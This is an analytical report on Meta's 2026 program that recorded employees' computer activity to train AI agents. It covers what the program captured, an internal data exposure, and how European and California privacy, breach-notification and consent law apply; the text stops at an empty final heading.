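# Meta's recording of employees' computer use to train AI: privacy, consent and employment law

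## What Meta recorded and what it told its staff

In April 2026 Meta began recording how its employees in the United States use their work computers, under a program called the Model Capability Initiative (MCI). Software on their laptops logged mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes and took occasional screenshots. Meta intended to use this data to train AI models to do office tasks on their own. Employees could not opt out at first, and many objected. *Meta pauses an AI training program that tracks employees' keystrokes* (Rollet and Dixit, 2026) reported that Meta paused the program on 22 June because sensitive data had been accessible across the entire company. The program was still on hold in mid-September. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta indicated that taking part would be optional if MCI resumed, and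 it had not explained whether it ever used the recordings to train a model.

American employers have long monitored work computers. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, said in Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026) that companies have historically used logging and screenshot software to look for misconduct or activity unrelated to work. Employers monitoring for those purposes have no interest in records of ordinary work. Meta wanted MCI to collect those records, so it had reason to keep them for every employee.

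### Why a developer wants recordings of people at work

Meta wanted the recordings so that it could build computer-use agents, AI systems that operate ordinary software as a person does, by reading the screen, clicking and typing. Such an agent typically receives an instruction ("move Thursday's meeting to Friday") and an image of the screen, then outputs a single action, such as a click at a particular point. The computer carries out the action, and the agent receives a new image of the screen and chooses again. A task that takes a person half a minute can take twenty of these rounds, and a mistake in one round leaves the agent with the wrong screen in the next.

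Developers can teach an agent by imitation. They collect examples of what people did when faced with particular screens, then adjust the model until its choice of next action comes close to the person's. Each example needs the action, which is what the model is supposed to learn, and the screen, without which a click is only a pair of coordinates. A click therefore seems unlikely to teach a model much without some record of what the person was clicking on, though Meta's spokespeople describe screen content as secondary.

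Cases of this sort are scarce because the web holds plenty of finished office work but hardly any record of people producing it. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that AI agents have a lot of data but little footage of how to use it. Alexandr Wang, who now runs Meta's model-building group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, complained about this before he joined the company. In a 2024 interview quoted in Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, he said of the capabilities he wanted to build that "the biggest blocker is actually a lack of data". His company at the time, Scale AI, sold such data, and Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025.

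A research scientist at Meta made the case for the recording to staff on 21 April, in a memo that Reuters saw. The scientist wrote that Meta's models struggled to replicate some of the ways people interact with computers, such as choosing from dropdown menus and using keyboard shortcuts, and that employees could help "simply by doing their daily work". Dropdown menus are plausibly difficult because their contents are hidden until someone opens them, and they may close if the pointer strays. Keyboard shortcuts leave no mark on the screen, so even a perfect video of someone at work would not show which keys they pressed, and a developer who wants to teach shortcuts to a model has to log the keyboard.

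Meta recorded its own staff and gave them no choice. Other developers of agents have typically used volunteers, sometimes paid, who agreed to have their activity recorded, according to a mid-May WIRED article that the forum user ataraxya copied out. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave his reason for using employees at a company meeting on 30 April. In leaked audio that Common Dreams (2026), a progressive news site, quotes at length, he told them that AI models "learn from watching really smart people do things" and that the average intelligence at Meta was significantly higher than among the people it could otherwise get to do the tasks.

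That argument about quality fits some kinds of work better than others. Zuckerberg's example was coding, where watching a strong engineer solve a problem might well teach a model something that watching a hired beginner would not. The argument is weaker for dropdown menus, which a temp can use as well as anyone. So Meta gave its staff two rather different accounts of what the recordings were for. The memo of 21 April concerned the mechanics of using a computer. In another memo a day earlier, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, had set out a much larger plan, in which "our agents primarily do the work" while employees direct them, review them and help them improve. Bosworth did not explain how Meta would train those agents, but a spokesperson, Andy Stone, acknowledged to Reuters that MCI data would be among the inputs.

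### What the tool captured

In April, Meta described the inputs as mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, plus occasional snapshots of the screen. On 29 May, the Reuters journalists Paul and Sterling reported that MCI was drawing data from more than 200 apps and websites, according to a list that Meta had shared with staff. A company spokesperson, Dave Arnold, confirmed the approximate number. The list included Gmail, and when employees worried that the tool would pick up their health or financial affairs there, Bosworth replied, in a message that Platformer published, that "it may be best not to check personal email on your work computer". Meta also acknowledged in a question-and-answer document that the tool would capture the contents of emails and direct messages sent to American staff, including those from colleagues abroad.

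It is less certain how much data the tool collected. Employees complained that MCI made their home internet usage jump, in some cases using up a month's allowance within days, according to internal posts that Paul and Sterling saw. Cursor positions and key presses take up very little space, so traffic on that scale suggests frequent images or other bulky data. That is hard to reconcile with the word "occasional", although a software fault could also explain the traffic. Arnold declined to answer detailed questions about the volume of data, but he said that Meta had installed the tool only on US employees' devices and that it focused on how people interact with computers rather than on the content of their screens.

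An invented example illustrates these descriptions. A recruiter at Meta in California has Gmail open in one window and a table of job candidates in another; suppose that both are on the list. At 10:02 she opens an email from a candidate, who gives his new phone number and says he can't talk on Thursday because he is having an operation. She selects the number, copies it with a keyboard shortcut, switches windows, clicks the row with his name and pastes the number. Then she opens a dropdown menu, moves past the entry she wants, goes back and picks "call next week". A colleague messages her on chat to ask where she will be at two. She types "dentist, back by 3" and returns to her email.

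Based on Meta's April description, the record of that minute would include the path of her cursor to the email and the click that opened it, the key presses for copying, switching and pasting, the overshoot in the menu and its correction, and her reply to the colleague, letter by letter. The overshoot is useful for training because a model that has only seen people succeed has no example of how to recover from a mistake. If a snapshot was taken during that minute, it might also show the candidate's name, his number and the news of his operation, or the other candidates' rows in the table.

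In this example, the recording captures private information along with the mechanical data, because a record of typing includes what the person typed. A tool would have to recognize that the information about the dentist is private before it could leave it out. The minute also contains information about at least three people, only one of whom is using the recorded laptop. The candidate does not work at Meta and would have no reason to know that the program existed.

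### What Meta promised and what staff found

Meta responded to early concerns with several assurances. Stone told Reuters that the company would not use the data for performance assessments or any purpose other than training models, and that safeguards protected "sensitive content", but he did not say which types of data Meta would exclude. Bosworth told staff that the project had completed a privacy review. When asked which kind, he answered "the usual kind?", according to Platformer. At the April meeting, Zuckerberg added that no human was looking at what people did on their computers, and that Meta was not using the data for surveillance or performance tracking.

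Employees could not check most of what Meta told them. They could not know in advance whether the company would keep its promises about how it would use the data, and they would be among the last to learn if it broke them. Nor could they check the findings of a review they had not read. They could, however, check what the tool collected, because it wrote log files and many of them knew how to read these.

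One employee analyzed the MCI logs with the help of Claude, the AI model of Meta's competitor Anthropic, and posted her findings internally. Paul and Sterling reported them on 29 May. By her account, Meta had attached MCI to its existing data security software, which gave the tool access to data that the April descriptions had left out: employees' code changes, the times their computers went to sleep and woke, the addresses of the web pages they visited, and whatever they copied and pasted. She said the tool stored this data unencrypted, and so less securely than the security software did. With that much data, she wrote, a developer could put together "a complete behavioral model" of an office worker's job. She thought it could help train an AI not only to click a dropdown menu, as Meta had described, but also to determine which menu to open, what to choose and what to do next.

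Arnold called the post's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" and declined to answer questions about its specific claims. Two other employees told Reuters that the post had disappeared, and Arnold declined to say whether Meta had removed it.

The analysis is credible but unconfirmed. Other employees replicated it, which makes an error by one person or a misreading by Claude less likely, though it is not known how independent the replications were. It is also technically plausible, because companies often buy security software to catch staff who copy confidential files or send them to outside websites, and such software has to monitor the clipboard and the browser. However, neither the logs nor the post is public. Arnold's denial is hard to weigh because it is so broad. It might mean that the tool never stored clipboard contents, or only that Meta did not intend to build a complete model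 of anyone's job. The analysis could be wrong about that intention even if its list of captured data were accurate. Meta could have specifically denied the clipboard claim or the encryption claim, but it chose not to.

In the invented example, clipboard capture would record the candidate's phone number as text when the recruiter copied it, even if no snapshot was taken then. The web address of the candidate table might identify the row she opened. Meta's assurance that it took only occasional pictures would then give the candidate very little protection, since the tool would have other ways of recording the same facts.

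After the exposure in June, Bosworth conceded that Meta's implementation of the tool had fallen short of the standards set in its privacy review, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. His statement supports the claim that Meta had carried out a review, but it also means that the review was a poor guide to how the tool worked in practice. It does not show what was in the logs.

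Of Meta's promises, the one about how it would use the recordings has the least evidence for or against it. No report has shown Meta using them to rate or discipline anybody. It is also unclear whether Meta used them for their declared purpose. Common Dreams, citing The New York Times, described a new team of about 2,000 employees that was set to build AI tools with the data, but Meta has not explained what it did with the recordings in the two months before the pause.

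### The petition and the flyers

The organized protest began in early May with an online letter to Zuckerberg and the rest of the leadership, the *Petition against the Model Capability Initiative*. The signatories demanded that Meta not collect "computer-use" data from employees, contract workers or interns to train AI models. They did not ask for an opt-out or better safeguards, so the partial exemptions Meta introduced in June did not satisfy them.

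Some of the petitioners' argument rests on facts about Meta's conduct that only insiders could know, so these are best treated as claims. They wrote that employees had asked which privacy reviews Meta had carried out, including the "people data reviews" that the petitioners called a requirement for processing employee data, and that nobody had provided a completed one. This does not flatly contradict Bosworth, because the petitioners said only that none had been provided, and Meta could have completed a review without sharing it. If their account is right, staff had only Bosworth's word that the reviews had been done.

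They also claimed that Meta had let executives opt out. They said this showed how little confidence the leadership had in its own safeguards, which they called vague. If true, the claim would be awkward for Meta, because Bosworth had told everyone else that they could not opt out of the recording on a work laptop. But the petition names no executive and cites no document. Such an exemption could also be innocent, since an executive's screen may show unpublished financial results or legal advice that a company has good reason to keep out of any dataset. Even then, the exemption would imply that the tool captured what was on the screen and that the safeguards could not be relied on to filter it.

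Given how the collection worked, the petitioners thought the tool would inevitably capture social security numbers, health information and other confidential material. Business Standard reports that employees elsewhere also raised concerns about passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. The petitioners did not trust Meta to protect this data. They cited a €91 million fine from Ireland's data protection regulator in 2024 for storing users' passwords in plain text, and an incident in March 2026 in which an employee followed an AI agent's wrong instructions and exposed sensitive user data. They also cited California's privacy statutes, which give employees rights over the data their employer holds, and objected on principle to companies taking training data from employees who had not consented.

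What happened in June supported the warning about security. People who object on principle would oppose MCI even if Meta had encrypted every file and shown the data to no one, while people who care only about leaks could accept a more secure version of the program. Both groups signed the petition, and its text does not distinguish between them.

On 12 May, employees put up flyers in at least five US offices, according to *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push* (Bansal, 2026). Reuters' *Meta employees protest against mouse tracking tech at US offices* (2026) reports that the flyers appeared in meeting rooms, on vending machines and on top of toilet paper dispensers, with the question "Don't want to work at the Employee Data Extraction Factory?" Both the flyers and the petition cited the National Labor Relations Act, the federal law that protects workers who organize to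 improve their conditions. Two employees told WIRED that Meta had taken some of the flyers down, which the company declined to comment on.

Reports give different numbers of signatures because the count kept rising. Reuters' *Meta lays out details of May 20 restructuring in internal document* (2026) put it above 1,000 on 19 May. The timeline in Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026) puts it above 1,500 on 3 June, citing the BBC, and above 1,800 on 11 September, citing Business Insider. Bansal gave a figure of over 1,600 on 17 June. According to the WIRED article that ataraxya copied, the figure of nearly 20,000 that also appears in coverage of the protest is the number of employees who saw an engineer's internal post urging colleagues to sign, not the number who signed.

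The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) reports that Meta had 78,865 employees before the spring layoffs, so 1,800 signatures come to a little over 2% of the company. The share could be higher among the people Meta was recording, since the headcount is worldwide and MCI covered only the United States. Some employees who were reluctant to sign the petition delayed installing the software instead and tolerated the on-screen reminders.

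They had reason to be cautious. On 23 April, two days after the memo about MCI, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 10% of its staff. It cut about 8,000 jobs on 20 May and moved 7,000 people into AI roles the same week, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. Many employees concluded that they were training their replacements. Bosworth's memo about agents that do most of the work gave them grounds for thinking so, at least as a description of where the company was heading. The timing is much weaker evidence that Meta used the recordings to decide whom to dismiss. Meta had ruled out any such use, and it had been recording for only a month when it made the cuts.

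### Four legal terms

Most of the legal argument over MCI depends on a few terms. The first three come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main law on personal data, which has applied since 2018.

Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. This covers both the candidate's phone number and the recruiter's fumble with the dropdown menu, as long as somebody can connect the fumble with her.

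The GDPR allows an organization to process personal data only on one of six grounds, called legal bases. These include consent, a contract with the person, and legitimate interests. Legitimate interests lets an organization process data for its own ends if the processing is necessary and the person's rights do not outweigh those ends.

Purpose limitation bars an organization from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. The candidate wrote his email to arrange a phone call. If the log-file analysis is right, Meta also used clipboard records from software it ran for security as training material, which would raise the same question about those records.

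The difference between notice and consent matters in both the United States and Europe. Notice means that the employer tells people about the recording, while consent means that it records them only if they freely agree. Ajunwa told Reuters that US federal law sets no limit on the surveillance of workers and that state laws require at most that employers inform them in broad terms. Meta informed its American staff through the April memos, the list of apps and the question-and-answer document, but did not ask for their consent. "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop," Bosworth wrote, which an analysis by Tech Policy Press takes to mean that Meta regarded producing the data as part of the job. Meta's notice may also have been incomplete, because its April descriptions, as Reuters reported them, did not mention the clipboard or the addresses of web pages.

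## The internal exposure and the duties it triggers

On Thursday 18 June 2026 Meta learned that employees with no role in MCI could read data the program had collected, according to a timeline from Stephane Kasriel, a vice president who oversees AI research at the company (Outlook Business, 2026). Engineers deployed a fix within four hours, but it failed to lock down the data. The news site SQ Magazine reported that engineers later had to add further restrictions, and that Kasriel told employees some data derived from MCI had become accessible to more people than intended.

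On Monday 22 June, an engineer warned in an internal security notice that everyone at the company could still access the data. The notice, which WIRED saw, described the extent as "employee data across 45,000 hive tables". Meta graded the incident SEV 2 on an internal scale from 0 (most severe) to 5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Meta pauses mandatory AI training program that tracked employee keystrokes*.

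Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton at first confirmed to WIRED only that the company was investigating. Within hours, as critical comments poured into internal forums and WIRED was publishing its story, Clayton added that Meta was pausing the program indefinitely. According to WIRED's *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, employees heard about the pause after the press did. A source told Reuters that the recording was still running for some users on Monday afternoon, the news site Quartz reported, and Meta acknowledged that winding it down would take time.

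Kasriel's timeline does not include the date the data first became readable. The exposure lasted about four days if it began just before Meta noticed it, and about two months if it began with the program in April. Meta kept recording between 18 and 22 June, presumably because it believed the first fix had worked.

### How a wrong setting opens a table

Hive is the software behind Meta's data warehouse, which the company's analysts and researchers query to get large amounts of data at once. A Hive table is like a very large spreadsheet, typically divided by date and time. Meta's *Data logs* (2025), an engineering article about a different product, mentions that these tables may use access control lists (ACLs) for security.

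An access control list (ACL) names the people, groups and programs that may read or change a table. When an employee runs a query, the system allows it only if the list includes that employee or a group they belong to. If someone mistakenly adds a group that contains the whole company, any employee can query the table without having to break in.

On the day of the pause, Bosworth wrote to staff that "we had misconfigured ACLs" and that Meta had to find out how it had happened and "track down every data access". TNW's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* summarized an interview with Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, in which Bosworth gave a somewhat different account. He said that only a handful of people could reach the data, but that a researcher working "downstream" had put a transformed version of it in the wrong place.

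Both accounts can be true if the permissions apply only to the table and are not copied with its data. Suppose ten people may read the table that holds the recruiter's recorded minute. One of them writes a program that turns each recording into a training example and saves the results in a workspace open to everyone at Meta. The new table takes its permissions from the workspace. The ACL on the original table is still correct, but if the program kept the text of the candidate's email, anyone at Meta can now read that he is having an operation.

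Copies of this kind might also explain why the first fix failed. Engineers could have corrected the ACL on every table they knew about and missed others, or a scheduled job could have recreated the tables with the old setting. Meta has not said whether either happened, or how one researcher's mistake affected 45,000 tables. An automated process that writes a new table for each batch of data could produce that many, but this is a guess. The number of tables is a poor measure of the harm, since a table can hold a single row or billions.

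In the spring, Bosworth had assured employees that the data was "tightly controlled" and protected by the same storage systems and access controls as Meta's other sensitive datasets. If his later account is accurate, that may have been true of the original tables. But those controls gave employees little protection, because people with access could evidently copy the data somewhere less secure.

### What the tables held

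The best evidence comes from internal documents that WIRED viewed, which listed "full prompts and transcriptions, private conversations, people and performance data". The prompts are presumably what employees typed into AI tools. The source of the transcriptions is less clear, because Meta's April descriptions of MCI did not mention audio, but they could be meeting transcripts that employees had open on their screens. A manager who writes a performance review on a recorded laptop adds it to the dataset, so the presence of performance data does not show that Meta broke its promise not to use MCI to assess anyone.

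The evidence for tax and medical records is weaker. Quartz attributes that claim to one employee, and the list WIRED quotes does not include them. The claim is plausible, since MCI covered Gmail, but it matters how the employee knew. If the employee had seen colleagues' medical records in the tables, at least one person had viewed the exposed data. But an employee who remembered having a tax return on screen in May could have made the same claim without opening the tables.

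Clayton said that Meta had "no indication at this time" that any employee had improperly accessed the data. Clayton said this on the day of the security notice, when Bosworth was still telling staff that Meta needed to trace every access. The statement also leaves open that people opened the tables for reasons Meta considers proper. One employee who was "incensed" by the exposure also wrote of seeing no evidence of malicious access, according to Quartz, but this is weak evidence because most employees presumably could not see who had queried a table. Bosworth promised to share the findings, but Meta has not made any public.

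### Whether access by colleagues is a breach in Europe

When Bosworth told Thompson "There was no breach here," he apparently meant that no outsider had got in. The GDPR's definition is broader and does not mention outsiders. Article 4(12) defines a personal data breach as a failure of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorized disclosure of it or access to it.

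Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), Meta's lead regulator under the GDPR, has already applied this definition to the company's own staff in a case about the plain-text passwords that the MCI petitioners cited. According to the DPC's *Summary of Decision of the Data Protection Commission* (2024), Meta discovered in January 2019 that it had accidentally stored the passwords of tens of millions of EU users in readable form on its internal systems. Meta's position was that this was not a personal data breach.

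The DPC disagreed. It found a breach of security because the storage violated Meta's own policy and industry standards. It found unauthorized disclosure or access because employees could have read the passwords, without requiring proof that any had. It also found a "loss" of data because Meta had lost control of the passwords without knowing it. The Irish law firm Matheson points out in *DPC Adopts Broad Interpretation of Definition of “Personal Data Breach”* that the employees who could have read the passwords were bound by confidentiality agreements, but this did not change the result.

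The MCI exposure fits that reasoning closely. People who should not have had access could read Meta's tables, and Meta did not know until 18 June. Bosworth conceded that the tool fell short of its privacy review, which resembles the policy violation in the password case. The main doubt is whether the reasoning will survive Meta's appeal. Matheson reported in February 2025 that Meta was arguing, among other things, that the DPC had misread the definition. If the courts agree with Meta, a regulator may need evidence that somebody read the data, not just that employees could have.

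A company must notify the regulator of a breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. Counted from 18 June, that period ended on Sunday 21 June, the day before the security notice. Meta could argue that the period started later, for instance when it established whose data was in the tables. But in the password case, the DPC treated Meta as aware from the day its data protection team learned of the stored passwords, even though Meta did not consider their storage a breach. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours, which would have ended on Monday 22 June, the day of the pause.

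Breaches that are unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt from notification. Meta relied on this exemption in the password case, where its investigation had found no sign of abuse. The Irish Times' *Facebook owner Meta fined €91m by Irish Data Protection Commission* (2024) quotes a Meta spokesperson as saying at the time of the fine that there was "no evidence that these passwords were abused or accessed improperly". Clayton's statement about MCI is very similar. But the DPC held that Meta could not reasonably have ruled out the risks within the notification period, given how sensitive the passwords were, how many people were affected and how easily someone might have matched the passwords to accounts.

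MCI would involve far fewer Europeans. But private conversations and performance data are sensitive too, and colleagues can often tell who they are about. The recordings might also contain passwords, since a keystroke log captures any password an employee types unless the software filters it out.

The DPC fined Meta €8 million for failing to notify in time, €8 million for failing to document the breaches and €75 million for inadequate security. Meta had code that removed likely passwords from data before storing it, and the largest fine arose because Meta had not applied that code to the server in question. The DPC called this a serious and systemic failure. Meta said that MCI had safeguards for "sensitive content" but did not describe them. A regulator would want to know what they removed and whether the researcher's copy had gone through them.

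The fine for poor documentation is also relevant to Bosworth's remark. Meta had not formally documented its assessment of the passwords because it had concluded there was no breach. The GDPR requires companies to document every personal data breach, even those too minor to report, so a company that wrongly decides it had no breach can violate this duty too.

These duties arise only if the GDPR covers some of the exposed data. Meta installed MCI only on American employees' laptops, but the tool captured messages from their colleagues abroad. TNW's *Meta will let employees stop being tracked* reports that the program was collecting substantially more data about European employees than Meta had publicly acknowledged. It is unknown whether any of this data was in the open tables, and press coverage of the exposure does not mention a notification to the DPC.

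An internal exposure can also lead a regulator to examine why the company had the data at all. In October 2019, a configuration error at the clothing retailer H&M made detailed notes on employees' private lives readable across the company for several hours. Hamburg's data protection commissioner learned of the notes from the press and ordered H&M to freeze the contents of the network drive, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Hamburg Commissioner Fines H&M 35.3 Million Euro for Data Protection Violations*. The commissioner fined H&M for the monitoring that the error had revealed. If a European regulator took the same approach to Meta, the decision to record employees would probably matter more than the access control lists.

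### California's notification law

California's breach notification statute, Civil Code section 1798.82, is much narrower than the GDPR. A business must notify California residents if an unauthorized person has acquired their unencrypted personal information, or if the business reasonably believes so. An employee who could have opened a table but never did has not acquired anything, so the reasoning in the DPC's password decision would not be enough to require notice.

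The statute also covers fewer kinds of data. It defines personal information as a person's name together with an item from a list that includes social security numbers, driver's license numbers and medical information, or a username or email address together with the password. In the recruiter's minute, the candidate's name and phone number would not qualify. His operation probably would, and "dentist, back by 3" is borderline. Most private conversations and performance reviews would not qualify unless they mentioned something on the list. Tax and medical records are much more likely to qualify, so the claim that they were exposed matters most in California, although it has the least evidence behind it.

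It is not a breach if an employee acquires the information in good faith and for the business's purposes, provided that the employee does not misuse it and no further unauthorized disclosure follows. This exception would cover the engineer who checked the tables to confirm the fault, but not someone who looked up a colleague's performance rating. The employee who searched the tables for recordings of himself is a harder case. His motive is understandable, but it is difficult to describe the search as serving Meta's purposes, and he may have acquired other people's data in the process.

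Whether Meta had a duty to notify anyone under this statute would therefore depend on the access records that Bosworth said Meta had to trace. It probably had no duty if they show that only the engineers repairing the fault opened the tables, but it probably did if they show other employees downloading medical information. If the records are incomplete, Meta would have to decide what it could reasonably believe.

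Encryption could matter as well. The employee who analyzed the MCI logs in May said that the tool stored its data unencrypted, but she may not have meant the warehouse tables. Encrypting those tables would not have helped much if the system automatically decrypted the data for anyone the ACL allowed to query them.

Since January 2026, businesses have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the people affected, with some exceptions. If more than 500 Californians are affected, they must also send a copy of the notice to the state's attorney general. Meta might struggle to identify everyone affected. Meta explains in its engineering article that to find one user's data in Hive, it has to scan every row and check a column that identifies the data's owner. In an MCI table, that owner would presumably be the employee whose laptop Meta recorded. The search would therefore find the recruiter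 but miss the candidate, whose name appears only in the text of an email or in a picture of the recruiter's screen.

### The right to sue and the federal decree

The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) lets people sue a business over certain breaches without proving a financial loss. They can claim between $100 and $750 per incident, a range that the state adjusts for inflation, or their actual damages if those are higher. This right to sue covers types of data similar to those in the notification statute. The claimant must show that the business's failure to maintain reasonable security led to both unauthorized access and "exfiltration, theft, or disclosure".

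Meta's employees would have a fairly good argument that the company's security was unreasonable. They could point to Bosworth's concession and the failure of the first fix. Meta could reply that a configuration mistake does not make its security unreasonable, and that its engineers responded within four hours.

The other requirement looks harder for employees to meet. Access alone is not enough, so they would need to show that someone took the data or that Meta disclosed it. They could argue that making a file readable to tens of thousands of colleagues is a disclosure. Meta would answer that the data never left the company. The provision's wording allows both arguments, because it does not specify who has to receive the data and lacks the notification statute's exception for employees acting in good faith. Evidence that somebody copied the tables would make the claim much stronger.

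The sums are modest for a company of Meta's size. If, for illustration, 10,000 people had qualifying claims, the statutory damages would total $1 million to $7.5 million before adjusting for inflation. The DPC's fine for inadequate password security was ten times the upper figure.

Meta also has obligations to the US Federal Trade Commission under a consent decree that, WIRED reports, runs until 2040 and requires the company to maintain processes to avoid breaches. The decree arose from Facebook's handling of its users' data, so it would be most relevant if the recordings showed users' accounts. They may have, because some employees work with such accounts. A former employee who had opposed MCI also told WIRED that workers had warned of risks to customer data as well as their own. No report has established that user data was in the exposed tables.

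### Where the program stands

Kasriel said Meta would restart MCI only when it was "confident in the effectiveness of our data protection controls". He added that the company had already gathered enough data to assess the tool's long-term value. His statement suggests that the pause set the company back less than it would have in April, though it does not mean that Meta had enough data to train its models.

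Bosworth also told Thompson that Meta had expanded the opt-outs because the program had been collecting too much similar data. "Variance is far more important than a high volume of the same thing," he said. He said that within a couple of weeks of the launch, employees could pause the recording whenever they liked, for as long as they liked. Reports from the time describe a more limited concession in June that let them pause it for 30 minutes at a time. His technical point is plausible. The thousandth recording of someone choosing from the same dropdown menu probably adds very little to a model's training, so Meta could let many employees decline without losing much, as long as those who remained did sufficiently varied work.

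In mid-September 2026, Meta still described the program as suspended, not cancelled, according to Business Standard. Opponents demanded that the company scrap MCI "entirely, immediately, forever", and even the optional version that Meta had indicated would not meet that demand. As of early December, there was no public sign that Meta had restarted or ended the program.

Meta had also not said whether it had used the recordings to train any model. If it had, correcting the access control lists would have secured the tables but not removed what the model had learned from them. The pause stopped new recordings but did not delete the old ones, and Meta has not said what it intends to do with them.

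## Whether employees can freely agree to be recorded

Meta has indicated that employees could choose whether to take part if it restarts MCI. They had no choice in April and only a limited one in June. But an employee may agree only to avoid trouble with their employer. European regulators presume that a worker's consent is not freely given, while American courts sometimes infer consent when a worker keeps working after receiving a notice.

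### What Meta changed in June

Kasriel announced the first concessions in a memo on 2 June. Paul (2026), in *Exclusive-Meta scales back plan for internal mouse-tracking tech, citing staff concerns*, reported that employees could now pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask to be exempted. Kasriel wrote that Meta remained confident in its original privacy protections but had heard employees' concerns about personal data, battery life and "wanting more control over when capturing happens".

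Meta intended the pause for employees who wanted to "catch up on something personal", according to heise's *After protests*, and the recording resumed automatically afterwards. Someone who wanted no recording would have had to pause it 16 times in an eight-hour day, if Meta allowed consecutive pauses. The pause also works only for private matters that an employee can anticipate. The recruiter in the earlier example learns of the candidate's operation by opening his email, and a snapshot may capture it before the recruiter can pause the recording.

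The exemptions were narrow. HNGN's *Meta Scales Back Plan To Track Employee's Computer Activity* (2026) lists three groups who could apply: people who regularly handle sensitive material, remote staff with limited bandwidth, and staff who often work where they can't plug in a laptop. TNW noted that the memo did not give the criteria for approval. None of the listed grounds covers an employee who objects to being recorded. If Meta had been asking for consent, it would have had to let employees say no without giving a reason, but they had to justify their requests and Meta could reject them.

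The memo also described new privacy measures. Meta would summarize activities instead of recording the exact words employees typed, and only a few engineers could see the raw data, heise reported. Summaries could leave out private details, so "Dentist, back by 3" might become "replied to a colleague". However, the tables that Meta found exposed three weeks later still contained full prompts and private conversations, according to documents WIRED saw. That data may predate the change, so it doesn't prove that the summaries failed.

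Employees opposed to MCI said the pause did not go far enough and continued to demand that Meta scrap the program, Business Standard reported. In the petition, they had accused companies of "nonconsensually extracting" their employees' data. According to WIRED, an engineer wrote in a widely shared internal note that scraping people's screens without their consent felt like an invasion of privacy and amounted to exploitation.

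The petitioners complained about the lack of consent, but they also asked Meta not to collect this data from employees at all, which would rule out even a voluntary program. Those two positions are consistent if employees can never really refuse their employer, and European regulators come close to saying that they can't.

### The European conditions

The GDPR does not generally protect Americans whom an American company records in California, but it is a useful standard for judging Meta's terms because it defines consent in much more detail than American law does.

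The GDPR requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous", and expressed through a statement or a clear affirmative action (Article 4(11), quoted in Aphaia's *EDPB published GDPR consent guidelines*, 2020). It also requires that people can withdraw consent as easily as they gave it, and that the organization can prove they gave it.

Consent is free only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. WP29, a working party of European data protection regulators, wrote in 2017 that employees are "seldom in a position to freely give, refuse or revoke consent" because they depend on their employer. It advised employers to rely on another legal basis in all but exceptional situations. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which replaced the working party in 2018, takes much the same view. According to a summary of its guidelines on the Czech site danovky.cz, employers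 can hardly prove that employees agreed without fear of repercussions.

Part of the difficulty is therefore proving that employees agreed freely. Some engineers at Meta may have been happy to help train an agent, but Meta could not easily have told them apart from colleagues who agreed because they were worried about their jobs. Employees had good reason to worry that spring, because Meta was about to lay off a tenth of its staff and had made the use of AI a factor in performance reviews, according to Futurism. Meta's promise not to use the recordings in those reviews would not have reassured everyone, since an employee could believe it and still expect that refusing would look bad.

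The EDPB accepts consent at work if refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to shoot in part of an office. The employer asks the people who sit there for their consent to appear in the background, and those who decline get equivalent desks elsewhere until the filming ends. Greece's regulator seems to leave less room for exceptions. According to a JD Supra summary of its opinion, consent in employment cannot count as freely given because of the clear imbalance between the parties.

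MCI is very different from the film crew's recording. The filming is brief and has little to do with anyone's job, and the employer presumably doesn't care who moves desks. Meta wanted to record people for as long as they worked and had a commercial interest in their agreement. A voluntary version of MCI might still qualify for the exception, but Meta would have to show that employees lost nothing by declining.

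### How Meta's terms compare

Under the April terms, employees could not refuse to be recorded, so they could not consent. The tool did apparently show permission pop-ups. Some employees ignored them, according to Shopifreaks' *Meta scales back its employee tracking tool after staff backlash* (2026), and heise reported that others disabled the program through their device settings. The pop-ups may have been the standard prompts that an operating system shows before it lets a program record the screen. Clicking "allow" is an affirmative action, but it is not a free choice when the employer does not allow employees to refuse.

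The June terms are better but still fall short. According to the law firm blog Alston Privacy's account of the working party's opinion, an employee must consent actively and for a specific purpose, and may change her mind at any time. MCI recorded by default, so an employee who did nothing had not actively agreed. The EU's highest court held in 2019 that leaving a pre-ticked box ticked is not consent, and leaving the recorder running seems no different. Pausing the recording did not amount to withdrawing consent either, because Meta's pause ended after half an hour and a withdrawal lasts until the employee decides otherwise.

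Consent must also be specific, which would be a problem for Meta. It described the purpose as training AI models, which covers both teaching an agent to use dropdown menus and building agents that "primarily do the work". An employee might agree to help with the menus but object to helping automate her own job. The EDPB expects organizations to seek separate consent for each purpose, though Meta could argue that it had only one.

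Employees also need accurate information before they agree. The analysis of the log files suggested that the April descriptions may have been incomplete, but the June assurance about access is a clearer problem. Anyone who accepted the recording because they were told only a few engineers could see the raw data would have been relying on controls that failed to keep MCI data from the rest of the company.

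An optional program could meet all of these conditions, but Meta has not explained what "optional" would mean. The recorder could stay off until an employee turns it on, or run until the employee turns it off. Only the first could count as consent under the GDPR. If Meta asked for consent, it would also have to accept a refusal or withdrawal. According to the JD Supra summary, the Greek regulator does not let an employer continue under a different legal basis after an employee withdraws consent.

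### Wiretap law and implied consent

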